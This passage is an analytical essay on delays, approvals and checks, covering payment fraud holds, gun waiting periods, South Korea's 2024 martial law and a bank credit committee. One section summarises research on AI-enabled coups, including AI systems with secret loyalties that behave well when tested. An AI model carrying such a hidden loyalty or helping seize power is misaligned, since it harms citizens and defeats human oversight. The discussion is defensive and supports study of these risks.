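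The government forecast that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments would raise a fraud alert, with a best estimate of 0.12%, or about 8 million a year. It also expected the rule to save businesses, mainly banks, about £9.3 million a year, or just over £1 per alert. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee, the forecast discussed the harm from delaying legitimate payments but didn't include a monetary value for it in the total. A four-day delay can easily cost someone more than £1, so on these figures the rule is worthwhile only if banks clear most alerts quickly.

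The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) includes a formal consultation planned for December 2026. The consultation would be a good time to ask banks how many payments they hold, for how long, and how many of these turn out to be legitimate.

### Purchases by AI agents

The UK hold rule doesn't cover card payments, which many AI agents now use to shop. An agent can find a product and pay for it without its user looking at the basket, so the user also loses a chance to change her mind before paying.

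Card networks mostly respond by setting limits in advance. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa's rules for platforms that let agents buy things require them to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* lists spending limits, permitted types of shop and required approvals among Visa's user controls. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce standards* describes digital tokens that tie an agent to one user, so purchases can go ahead without the user's constant involvement.

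In March 2026, Santander and Mastercard completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, as The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents. The FCA said in March that it was considering whether payments by AI agents need new rules, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026).

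A timer before payment could help the user if she were notified and could cancel, though it wouldn't make the agent reconsider. Card customers can already do something similar after paying, by disputing the charge. But Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says the deadlines and evidence rules for disputes assume that people shop at human speed, and that it isn't obvious who should be responsible for an agent's mistake. It seems sensible to require approval only for large purchases or unfamiliar shops, because users who had to approve everything would probably develop the same approval fatigue as Claude Code's users.

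### Waiting to buy a handgun

American gun laws provide some of the best evidence on delay itself, because some states make every handgun buyer wait, typically for two to seven days. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014. They compared states whose laws changed with other states over the same years, the difference-in-differences method that Wu and Meyer used in Indiana. Their equation is

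ln r = α + λ + βW + γB + δX + ε

Here r is a state's rate of gun homicides or suicides in a given year. α captures lasting differences between states, and λ captures changes that affect the whole country in that year. W is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 if it doesn't, and B does the same for background checks. X is other influences, such as poverty and alcohol consumption, and ε is what remains unexplained. The researchers wanted to estimate β, the effect of the waiting period.

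Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11%, but this result didn't hold up in an analysis that allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some versions of the analysis suggested that some people switched to other methods of suicide.

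States that choose a waiting period may differ from others in ways the equation does not control for. Luca and colleagues therefore also looked at a federal law, the Brady Act, which imposed a new five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. They again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides.

Ludwig and Cook had studied the same law in 2000 and found no significant effect on homicides overall. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently, because some states that Ludwig and Cook counted as affected already had waiting periods or had chosen instant background checks instead. The correction is reasonable, but it is a little worrying that the result depends on it.

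The police also used the Brady wait to check the buyer's background. The equation has a term for background checks, but it can't separate their effect from that of the wait well where both were introduced together.

Luca and colleagues suggest that anger fades during the wait, that the opportunity for violence may pass, and that people with only a temporary motive may not buy a gun at all. If these were the only reasons for the 17% reduction, about one gun homicide in six would have to depend on a handgun bought on impulse or shortly before the killing. That seems high, since many killers already have a gun or get one without going to a dealer. Waiting periods probably prevent some homicides, but the size of the reduction is less certain, and so is how much of it comes from the wait alone.

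### Pausing before accepting AI advice

When someone reads an AI model's advice, a pause has to help by making her think, because she is not usually angry or under a fraudster's influence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by replacing ingredients, with advice from an AI system. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

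Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance (accepting the AI's advice when it was wrong) compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose between such designs by asking its users would probably pick one of the less effective ones.

UNSW BusinessThink describes a more recent experiment by Gosline in which some people received AI-generated content immediately, while others encountered short delays or prompts to review it. The second group caught more errors without taking much longer. Neither this account nor MIT Sloan's account of the Accenture writing task gives the number of participants or the size of the effect. Gosline's description groups the delays with the prompts, so it is unclear whether a delay alone would have helped.

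Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion is easier to justify than making them wait. Gosline says that once people have seen an AI's suggestion, about 60 to 80% of their final work mirrors it. Someone who has already reached her own answer is a more independent check than someone watching a countdown, who may only be waiting for it to end. But she has to do much of the task herself, which takes up time the AI was supposed to save. An organisation might reasonably ask for this only on its most consequential decisions.

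In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that even having people decide before they see the AI's analysis has limits, because they must still make sense of a finished analysis they took no part in. They discuss systems that instead ask questions, or present evidence for and against each option, while the person is still thinking. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

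### Choosing what to delay

A timed delay is enough when people are likely to change their minds soon without help and can then easily cancel. Otherwise, somebody has to use the time to find something out, or the delay only postpones the decision. A bank that still suspects fraud on the fourth day of a hold but has learned nothing new faces the same choice as before the hold, because the Financial Conduct Authority says that a hold doesn't change the conditions for refusing a payment.

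A useful delay can still cost too much if it applies to everyone. The government's forecast implies about 6.8 billion payments a year. The costs per payment in this table are invented, and are set higher for held payments because the bank also questions the customer.

| Payments delayed | Number a year | Cost per payment | Total cost | Share of 2023 fraud losses it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
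| All | 6.8 billion | £0.10 | £680 million | 148% |
| Those that raise an alert | 8.2 million | £5 | £41 million | 9% |
| The most suspicious tenth of alerts | 0.82 million | £5 | £4.1 million | 0.9% |

Delaying every payment would cost more than all the money lost to fraud, even at 10p per payment. Holding only the most suspicious tenth of alerts would break even by preventing less than 1% of losses. Criminals can also plan around a predictable delay more easily. If every transfer took a day, a fraudster could warn the victim in advance and stay on the phone.

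Delaying only the risky cases requires some way to identify them. A bank can look at the size of a payment and who is receiving it, but a gun dealer usually can't tell which customer is angry, so a wait for every buyer may be the only practical option. Even so, states have mostly limited the wait to handguns, which account for 70 to 80% of gun homicides.

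## Orders that many people must carry out: South Korea's martial law of 2024

A waiting period is useful mainly when the person who made a decision might change her mind. But many decisions also need other people to carry them out, and those people can refuse, work slowly or report what is going on, even if the person in charge never reconsiders. An efficiency review would be unlikely to list this as a function, because nobody's job description includes stalling an unlawful order and most people never receive one. Several South Korean officers received such orders on the night of 3 December 2024.

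### The night of 3–4 December

President Yoon Suk Yeol was in a standoff with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. Martial law would let him use the army to restrict political life. The constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate before he declares it, and lets the Assembly demand that he lift it.

The cabinet check was a formality. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several have testified that he simply informed them of his decision, according to WPXI's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. The prime minister and the relevant ministers didn't sign the declaration, and courts later convicted Yoon of falsifying the official document to hide this.

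President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television at 22:27. Special forces wanted to fly to the National Assembly by helicopter, but Colonel Kim Moon-sang had to approve flights through Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that Kim refused three requests, the first at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have.

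Meanwhile, Yoon phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall, and others never got in. Citizens blocked the troops with their bodies (Prospect, *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea*). Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where a security officer held on to two of them as they pushed past staff (Park Ung, 2026, *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*). Yoon told the special forces commander that the lawmakers didn't seem to have a quorum yet and that soldiers should break down the doors and drag everyone out.

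At 01:02, all 190 lawmakers present voted to demand an end to martial law. The motion needed votes from 151 of the Assembly's 300 members, so it would have failed if the troops and police had stopped another 40 from voting. Martial law ended about six hours after it began.

### Who refused and who obeyed

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, it said that the Assembly was able to vote quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police", but that this didn't make Yoon's violations less serious.

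The court's phrase covers different kinds of behaviour. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly building, but told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where it stands. Yoon called the deputy head of the intelligence service and asked him to help arrest politicians, but the deputy didn't help. According to a lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2024), a counterintelligence officer turned back at a motorway rest stop because he thought his orders were unlawful.

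Military lawyers who objected to orders had mixed success. The army's 1st Corps sent no troops after its legal director called an order connected with the deployment illegal, though other corps did send troops. All seven lawyers at the counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers, but troops still entered the commission, took staff members' phones and filmed its computer systems.

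Many others obeyed. Prosecutors accused Kim Hyun-tae of leading the troops who broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power. He received 12 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). In September 2026 a court sentenced five senior commanders to between nine and 18 years. One of them, Lee Jin-woo, had told his soldiers to go unarmed but had also passed on the order to drag lawmakers out. Choi (2026) reports in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* that the judges attributed the lack of direct force to citizens' resistance and to the passivity of field officers and soldiers.

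The police chief belongs in both groups. Won praises him for not arresting lawmakers or tracing the people on Yoon's list. But a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison, noting that officials had let soldiers into the compound while keeping lawmakers out (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026)).

Motives are hard to establish. Most of these accounts date from after martial law had failed, when anyone who had been slow or confused had good reason to claim they had acted on principle. Some officers may have been waiting to see who would win. Their delays gave the Assembly just as much time as delays on principle, but these officers might well have obeyed if Yoon's plan had looked more likely to work.

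It is also hard to say how much each refusal contributed. The helicopters landed 82 minutes before the vote. Without Colonel Kim's refusals, the soldiers would have had about two hours, but determined troops could probably have cleared the chamber in 82 minutes. Kim's delay worked because citizens and Assembly staff obstructed the troops and many soldiers held back.

Still, his refusal is the most instructive for anyone redesigning a process. He asked an ordinary question about a flight and got no proper answer, so he didn't have to decide whether the order was constitutional. The special forces also couldn't easily go around him, whereas Colonel Cho's unit was one of several on the way to the Assembly. A consultant who studied the approval desk a month earlier would have seen a man handling routine requests, and might reasonably have recommended replacing him with software.

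### If AI did these jobs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. It focuses on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

The report assumes that power depends on cooperation. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. Events in Korea support this. Yoon had his defence minister and several senior commanders on his side, but he still depended on colonels, pilots and ordinary soldiers.

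The argument also assumes that some of these people will refuse, or that leaders expect them to and therefore don't try. The Korean case supports the first possibility, though much of the resistance came from citizens and lawmakers. It isn't evidence of deterrence, since Yoon went ahead. Deterrence is hard to observe because presidents who considered something similar and dropped the idea would rarely make the news.

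A third premise is that AI will be able to do these people's jobs. We can't learn from the Korean case whether it will, but the case suggests which jobs matter. Several of those who refused worked at desks, approving flights, giving legal advice or running an intelligence service. Software could replace many such people long before robots could replace soldiers, so a government could lose part of this check even if it had no armed robots.

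Finally, the AI systems must obey orders that people would have refused. Davidson and colleagues describe how leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Somebody could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the government but serves that person instead. A few officials with exclusive access to the most capable systems could plan and carry out much of a coup with little help. None of this happened in Korea, and it isn't inevitable, because people decide how to build these systems and who may use them. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

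### Refusing lawful orders

Officials can obstruct a legitimate government as well as an illegitimate one. In January 2025 investigators came to the presidential residence with a valid warrant to arrest Yoon, and his security service blocked them with barricades (The Korea Herald, *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*, 2026). The guards were obeying their president, but to the investigators they were officials refusing to cooperate with the law. Ministry staff who dislike a newly elected government can obstruct it less visibly by taking a year to do a month's work.

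Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 orders are unlawful. Officers refuse 60 of these, but they also wrongly refuse 1% of the 99,900 lawful orders, or 999. About 94% of all refusals are then mistakes.

The harm done when a subordinate wrongly refuses or delays an order depends on how easily a superior can correct the mistake. If the helicopters had been on a rescue mission, their commander could have told Colonel Kim so and lost perhaps two minutes. An open refusal with a reason can be answered, overruled or taken to court. Silent stalling is much harder to correct, and it is a large part of what the Constitutional Court credited.

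One remedy is to make open refusal safer. Michigan Public (2025) reported proposals to let South Korean soldiers and other public servants disobey unlawful orders. Courts also have to avoid deterring presidents from lawfully commanding the army in an emergency. For that reason, the judges who sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 declined to treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains. Yoon has appealed, and The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* reports that a ruling is due in January.

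### People who obey terrible orders

A historian might object that this check fails when it matters most. In 1980, South Korean troops enforcing martial law killed many protesters in Gwangju. That operation also needed many people, and enough of them cooperated. Won acknowledges that subordinates have carried out many of history's worst atrocities, and that questioning orders is difficult and usually not desirable.

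So needing many people to carry out an unlawful order isn't enough by itself to stop it. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) credits what happened in 2024 to four decades of work towards accountability, and reports that the defence ministry later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders. An army that rewards such people will probably have more of them. Prosecuting those who obey also encourages refusal, though less strongly when courts can't establish intent. In August 2026 a court acquitted two officers for this reason, including one who had helped secure the election commission's server room (Financial News, 2026).

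The objection is right that nobody should rely on refusal as the main protection against a coup. But Davidson and colleagues' argument only requires that people sometimes refuse and that loyal AI systems never would.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Perhaps AI systems could also refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws and giving them legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks for precedents for this arrangement, including in Spanish law, and examines its technical limits. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will follow the law, even when told not to, before entrusting them with government power.

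Such an agent might be better than a person at this. It would have no career to protect, and it could know the whole Martial Law Act. But somebody has to decide what counts as illegal. Suppose an AI agent had been handling Colonel Kim's requests at 22:46. If it had relied on the president's office to interpret the law, it would have approved the flight. If the company that trained it had made the final decision, a private firm could have vetoed the orders of an elected government. If it had tried to predict a court's ruling, it would have had minutes to settle a question that took the Constitutional Court four months.

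Yoon's decree was an easy case in the end, because the Constitutional Court was unanimous. An agent could refuse orders only in cases that clear, and otherwise ask for a reason or a second official's approval. It could also insist on simple procedural requirements, such as the ministers' signatures. Yoon's falsified document shows that the agent should confirm even these with the ministers themselves, as well as checking the file.

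An agent with a secret loyalty would presumably obey the law whenever somebody seemed likely to be checking, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it would behave during a coup.

### A fraud that needs ten people

Companies rarely have to worry about coups, but a fraud or a cover-up also needs people to cooperate. Suppose each person a fraud needs has the same chance q of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. If it needs n people, the chance that at least one reports it is

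1 − (1 − q)^n

| People needed | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |

Even if employees are mostly timid, a fraud that needs ten of them is about four times as likely to be exposed as one that needs two. Segregation of duties, which banks use for software changes, guarantees only that a fraud would need two people.

Real frauds are harder to expose than this, because a dishonest manager chooses accomplices carefully and divides the work so that most people involved see nothing wrong. A report also has to reach someone willing to act on it, as the employees who objected to Robodebt found.

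If a company replaces the ten employees with ten copies of one AI model, the decisions are no longer independent. A false invoice that gets past one copy will probably get past them all, so the chance of exposure is close to q for that model, however many copies there are. A model that reports 90% of frauds would be much better than ten employees who each report 10%, but one that reports 5% would be far worse. The manager may also be able to reword a request in private until the model accepts it, whereas an employee would remember the earlier attempts.

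Even so, keeping ten clerks just in case isn't worth the money. Eight extra clerks at £35,000 each cost £280,000 a year. If q is 5%, they raise the chance of exposure by about 30 percentage points. If there is a one in ten chance each year of a £5 million fraud, and exposure prevents the whole loss, they save about £152,000 a year on average. It would be cheaper to have two or three people who can see and stop any payment and report to somebody the manager doesn't control.

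## How to find out what a step does

Most functions are used more often than Colonel Kim's power to delay a coup, so an organisation can learn a lot about most steps without changing the process. This takes six kinds of inquiry, and the easiest come first because their results show the investigator what to look for later.

A hypothetical regional bank has a credit committee that meets for two hours every Tuesday. Six people attend, and they review about 12 applications a week, or 600 a year, for business loans above £250,000, spending ten minutes on each. An application waits three or four days on average for the next meeting. The bank has bought software that scores an application in seconds, and somebody has proposed abolishing the meeting.

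### Stated purpose and origin

The investigator begins by writing down the reason the bank gives for the meeting and the event that led to it. The credit manual gives the reason as "consistent lending decisions". The event is harder to find. It may be recorded in old board minutes or an auditor's report, or somebody close to retirement may remember it. Minutes from 2009 show that the bank set up the committee after a branch manager lent £3 million to a friend's property company.

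So the meeting began as a limit on one person's power to lend, which the manual doesn't mention. Since 2015 the payment system has released a loan only after two people approve it, which limits that power in much the same way. The meeting may have acquired other functions since 2009, so this overlap isn't enough to show that it is redundant. Writing down the purpose and origin at the start makes it harder for either side to invent a purpose later that suits its case.

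### What the records show

The next source is the loan committee's minutes, preferably from a year long enough ago that bad borrowers have had time to default. In 2021 the committee approved 540 of the 600 loans unchanged, changed the terms of 42, sent 12 back for more information and refused 6.

The committee acted on 60 loans, or 10%, so its refusal rate of 1% understates the meeting's effect. The rate also leaves out weak applications that branches never submitted because they expected awkward questions. Software approval boards may have a similar deterrent effect. A high refusal rate can mislead too. A committee that refuses 20% of loans may be turning away sound borrowers, refusing applications over a missing form and approving them unchanged a week later, or refusing loans that the bank's lawyers would have stopped anyway.

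The investigator therefore has to find out what happened to all 600 applicants, including the firms the bank refused, which can be looked up in public insolvency records. Suppose 15 of them had failed by 2026. The committee had approved 11 of those 15 applications unchanged, demanded extra security for three and refused one, so its catch rate was four out of 15, or 27%.

A committee that picked 60 loans at random would catch 10% of the failures on average. This one caught four of the 15, which seems better, but a random committee would catch at least that many about one year in 18, so the bank should look at several years. Failure is also only a rough sign of a bad decision, because a sensible loan can fail in a recession. And the committee acted on 56 loans to borrowers who didn't fail, some of whom may have lost a good loan for no reason.

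Process mining can speed up this work if the bank keeps its records in software. It relies on event logs, which list what happened in each case and when. These logs were originally a by-product of the systems that run a process, according to *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019). *Business Process Mining* (2016) describes three main uses. Process discovery maps the process from the log, conformance checking compares the log with the official procedure, and organisational mining studies, for example, who works with whom.

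At the bank, discovery might show that 80 applications a year go back to a branch in the two days before the meeting, a loop the manual doesn't mention. Conformance checking might show that 15 loans were paid out before the committee met, so its review could not have stopped those payments.

*Extended Event Log* (2024) explains that preparing the data can take a long time because analysts have to find, merge and clean it. *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (2019) adds that faults and typing mistakes can leave events missing or wrong, and that logs are often untrustworthy when people do part of the process on paper. Even a perfect log would reduce ten minutes of argument about a borrower to one line with a time and the word "approved". Analysts can recover some of the argument from email and message archives, but not what people said in the room. Staff who know that analysts are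 mining their messages may also change what they write.

### Watching the meeting

Somebody has to sit in on the committee's meetings to learn what happens there. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the case for this kind of study when offices were first buying computers. She observed staff carrying out an auditing procedure in accounts payable, and argued that working out what a written procedure means in an actual case is part of the job (Suchman, 1983). The bank's manual requires the committee to assess a borrower's ability to repay, but it doesn't cover what to do about a profitable firm whose finance director resigned last week.

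The investigator might sit in on four meetings and note what people ask, learn and settle. They might see a property lender discover that a colleague has already lent to two other firms in the same shopping centre, a branch manager hear why the committee distrusts a certain kind of sales forecast, or a junior analyst have to defend a paper in front of five people who have seen loans go wrong. The notes won't be perfect, since people prepare better when a stranger is watching and four meetings are a small sample. They will also be an interpretation. Suchman (2016) argues in *Making work visible* that this is true of every representation of work, including the ones people make of their own.

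Interviewers learn more by asking about particular cases than by asking what the meeting is for. An analyst who is asked what changed in the last loan application between Thursday and Tuesday may remember phoning the borrower's accountant on Friday and learning about an unpaid tax bill. The answers also show who uses the waiting time. If six of the bank's ten analysts make such calls, instant decisions would lose the evidence they gather. The wait is only a delay if nobody works on the files during it.

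Field studies have found functions where a reformer would be unlikely to look. For *Talking About Machines* (1996), Julian Orr studied repair technicians who normally worked alone. According to Books in Progress, he found that they solved the most baffling faults by discussing them, often through "war stories" about earlier repairs. A manager timing their work would probably have counted these conversations as breaks.

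In a catering firm described in *Vignette 1*, staff stamped, initialled and coded each invoice as it moved around the office, so the next person could see its history almost at a glance. A signature can therefore be useful to a colleague even if the signer decides nothing. Software that replaces it with a green tick may lose the record of who approved the invoice and when.

The investigator should also ask what skills people practise when they carry out a step. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a hospital group for a year as it introduced an AI system for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and the usual quality measures improved. But after a few months, specialists began to say things like "My intuition is rusting", and one admitted approving plans too quickly.

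The 42 participants took part in interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions, so the study has rich evidence about how the work felt. It has no comparison group, which makes it hard to tell how much skill people lost. Still, someone looking only at the hospital's performance figures would not have thought to ask about lost skill. At the bank, the junior analyst who defends a paper on Tuesday is also learning to judge loans, and no record of loan decisions would show this.

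A meeting can also recover information that a summary has lost. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that caveats and dissent can disappear as an analysis passes from analyst to summary to executive, even if everyone does a competent job. This is a theory without data, but the bank can check it easily. The investigator takes ten old files, lists the analyst's reservations, and counts how many reached the committee's papers. A paper might have mentioned "strong cash flow" but left out that it depended on one customer's contract. If a committee member asked about that contract anyway, the meeting recovered information missing from the paper.

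### Tracing near-misses

Another approach is to start with near misses and trace what caught them. Cancer clinics have done this thoroughly, because a mistake in radiotherapy can be impossible to undo and staff run many checks to prevent one. For *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues examined two clinics' records of 4,407 incidents that had not harmed a patient. They identified 292 that could have been serious and worked out which of 15 common checks could have detected each.

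Medical Xpress' *Combination of existing safety checks could greatly reduce radiotherapy errors* (2011) reported early results on which checks could have detected a set of radiotherapy incidents. A physicist's review of the treatment plan could have detected 63% of them, and no other single check could have detected half. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more didn't help. A test run of the machine with no patient present, a common check that often takes up a lot of staff time, would have prevented almost none of the incidents.

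A check can catch far fewer errors than it could detect in principle. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which physicists' reviews caught 38% of the errors they could have caught. If that figure applied at Ford's clinics, the reviews there would have caught about 24% of the serious incidents, rather than the 63% they could have caught.

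Riegel and colleagues reviewed 1,599 reports from their own department and recorded how often the most frequent errors were caught at the step that should have caught them. One of the physicists' plan checks caught 14 of 16 errors about which side of the body to treat, but only 10 of 32 errors in the radiation beam settings. An average catch rate would have hidden this difference, which the department would need to know to decide which parts of the check to automate.

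The same department holds a daily meeting at which doctors, physicists and planners review each prescription and the outlines used to aim the machine. Its physicists compared their checks with a published list of 46 high-risk failures. They judged that the meeting guarded at least partly against 24 of them, and that no other check guarded against 14 of those. Yet the near-miss reports contained fewer than 15 cases of badly drawn outlines. Riegel and colleagues think this is probably because people corrected the outlines in the meeting without reporting them. A near-miss database can therefore make a meeting look less useful than it is, even if the meeting prevents more errors than any other check.

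Before 2012 the department held the meeting weekly, after treatment had begun, so it rarely changed anybody's care. Once the meeting became daily and came before the planning stage, 28% of cases needed some change. Not every change corrects an error, but the comparison suggests that the bank can check whether branches are already telling customers they have the loan before the committee meets on Tuesday. If they are, the committee meets too late to affect the decision.

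The bank could list 20 near-misses from the past five years and note which step caught each one and which other steps could have. To find corrections that nobody reports, the committee's secretary could spend six weeks writing down everything that people correct in its meetings.

### Who pays and who would object

Six people meeting for two hours a week, 50 weeks a year, spend 600 hours, or an hour per loan. At £80 an hour, this comes to £48,000 a year, plus preparation. The bank's accounts include that cost but not what a borrower loses when the wait lets a faster buyer get the building.

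Governments use sludge audits to find burdens like the borrower's. Sunstein proposed these audits in *Sludge Audits*, and the Australian state of New South Wales developed the best-known method. According to the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, auditors work out how long each step takes and what that time costs the customer and the government, then rate how difficult the step is for the customer. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024) reports that 16 governments in 14 countries have run such audits, which also count psychological burdens such as the strain of understanding unclear rules.

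After changes to a New South Wales programme that gives away trees, customers spent 73% less time on the process, a saving valued at A$213 per order. Heritage NSW, the state agency that protects historic places, cut the processing time for planning referrals by 41 hours, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*. One of the agency's employees tried to nominate an item for the heritage register and found the process nearly impossible. A bank could do the same by having an employee apply for a business loan.

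The people who run the programmes reported these results, which measure time saved rather than whether officials now make better or worse decisions. Sludge means excessive or unjustified friction, so the audits also depend on knowing which friction is justified. The Queensland Department of Education's *Got sludge?* excludes cooling-off periods and secure logins as protective, but these are the easy cases. For a credit meeting, a sludge audit would give a good estimate of the burden of the wait, but the auditor would have to judge its benefits.

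The New South Wales team noticed that officials sometimes make a form difficult in order to keep out people who don't qualify. This makes the form harder for everyone and doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, which fits the evidence on ADHD drugs. The team also found processes that serve two customers with different interests. When a parent complains about a teacher, for example, the parent may want a quick answer while the teacher needs time to respond.

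A friction audit is a search for places to add friction as well as places to remove it. In an interview for *Can 'friction maxxing' help your organization?* (Tynan, 2026), the organisational psychologist Bob Sutton describes 13 questions for leaders deciding whether to add friction. The most important is whether a problem is so complicated that people feel confused or overwhelmed. Sutton also advises companies to record undocumented workarounds before they automate a process. The main weakness of such questions is that people have to recognise their own confusion, so a committee that is confident but wrong would see no reason to slow down.

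Finally, the investigator tells everyone affected that the bank may stop holding the meeting and asks what would go wrong. Some people will defend the meeting because attending gives them status, and some branch managers will want it gone because they dislike being questioned. The useful objections are claims the bank can check. If the risk officer says the bank would lend too much to one developer, the minutes should show how often the committee has prevented this. People who benefit without knowing it, such as a borrower whom the committee talked out of a ruinous loan, won't object.

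### What else does the same job

By now the bank has a list of functions, and it has to ask what else performs each of them.

| Function | Evidence | What else performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping managers from lending to friends | Minutes from 2009 | Two approvals in the payment system |
| Catching bad loans | Four of 15 in 2021 | Scoring software, partly |
| Noticing too many loans to one area | Seen in two of four meetings | Nothing |
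| Giving analysts time to gather evidence | Six of ten analysts | Nothing |
| Training junior analysts | Interviews | Courses, partly |

The meeting and the software can catch many of the same errors. Suppose the meeting could have caught 12 of the 20 near-misses and the software 14, with nine in common. Removing the meeting would then lose only three catches, because the software would still catch the other nine. That makes the meeting much less valuable as an error check. A monthly report on where the bank's loans are concentrated might replace the third function in the table for very little money.

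But the software's 14 catches may depend partly on the meeting, if analysts collect good figures because they expect questions on Tuesday. Two steps can also be each other's backup. If one project drops the meeting because managers visit every borrower, and another drops the visits because a committee reviews every loan at the meeting, the bank will lose both checks even though each project had a good reason.

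### Santander's five gates

With the Santander protocol, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try to turn this kind of inquiry into a calculation. They arrange the four risk scores described earlier as a series of gates. A role must pass each gate to reach the next, and the first failure decides the outcome.

| Gate | To pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Automation gains at least 15% | Keep the person |
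| 2. Loss of unwritten know-how (K) | Score below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| 3. Loss of fallback (F) | Score below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| 4. Exposure to regulation (E) | Score below 0.70 | Software executes, a person supervises |
| 5. Damage to trust (T) | Score below 0.70 | Software assists, a person decides |
| Final check | Weighted average below 0.60 | Software executes, a person supervises |

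The weighted average is

0.30·K + 0.25·F + 0.30·E + 0.15·T

The final check has a lower threshold so that it can catch roles with several moderate risks. A role that scores 0.65 on everything passes all the gates but fails the final check, because its average is also 0.65.

Each score combines three parts. For a British loan-approval role, the exposure to regulation is

E = 0.4·C + 0.4·J + 0.2·R

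where C is how much the decision matters to customers, J is the legal setting and R is the cost of bringing human oversight back later. The role affects customers directly, involves credit and uses sensitive data. Three bodies audit it, the law requires a person, regulators have imposed sanctions in similar cases, and restoring oversight would cost €200,000.

| Part | Calculation | After rescaling to 0–1 |
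|---|---|---|
| C | 0.4×0.8 + 0.4×1.0 + 0.2×0.6 = 0.84 | 1.00 |
| J | (0.3×1.0 + 0.4×1.0 + 0.3×0.8) × 1.1 = 1.034 | 0.913 |
| R | €200,000 ÷ €500,000 = 0.40 | 0.40 |

The factor of 1.1 is the protocol's adjustment for the UK. Rescaling compares each result with the lowest and highest possible values, so 0.84, the maximum, becomes 1. The score is 0.4 + 0.365 + 0.08, or about 0.85, and the role fails the fourth gate.

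If the law didn't require a person and everything else stayed the same, J would fall to 0.51 and the score to 0.68, which passes. The gate therefore mostly restates the legal requirement, which is useful to a compliance department but doesn't show what the loan officer contributes.

A further measure covers whole processes, because several automations that are each safe can together leave nobody able to step in. The automation density is

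ρ = working time in fully automated steps ÷ total working time

A density (ρ) of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless regulation requires a person in at least one step. In the protocol's example, a loan passes through five steps of equal length. If the bank automates all five, ρ is 1 and the warning appears. If the law requires a person to supervise the underwriting, ρ is 0.80, but the exception for regulation prevents the warning.

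The protocol also projects each score one, three and five years ahead. It assumes that exposure to regulation rises by 0.05 a year, so a role that scores 0.62 today would score 0.77 in three years. The bank could automate the role now and would have to reassess it in three years, although by this arithmetic the score crosses the threshold after about a year and a half. Santander's software doesn't make these projections yet.

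### Problems with the scores

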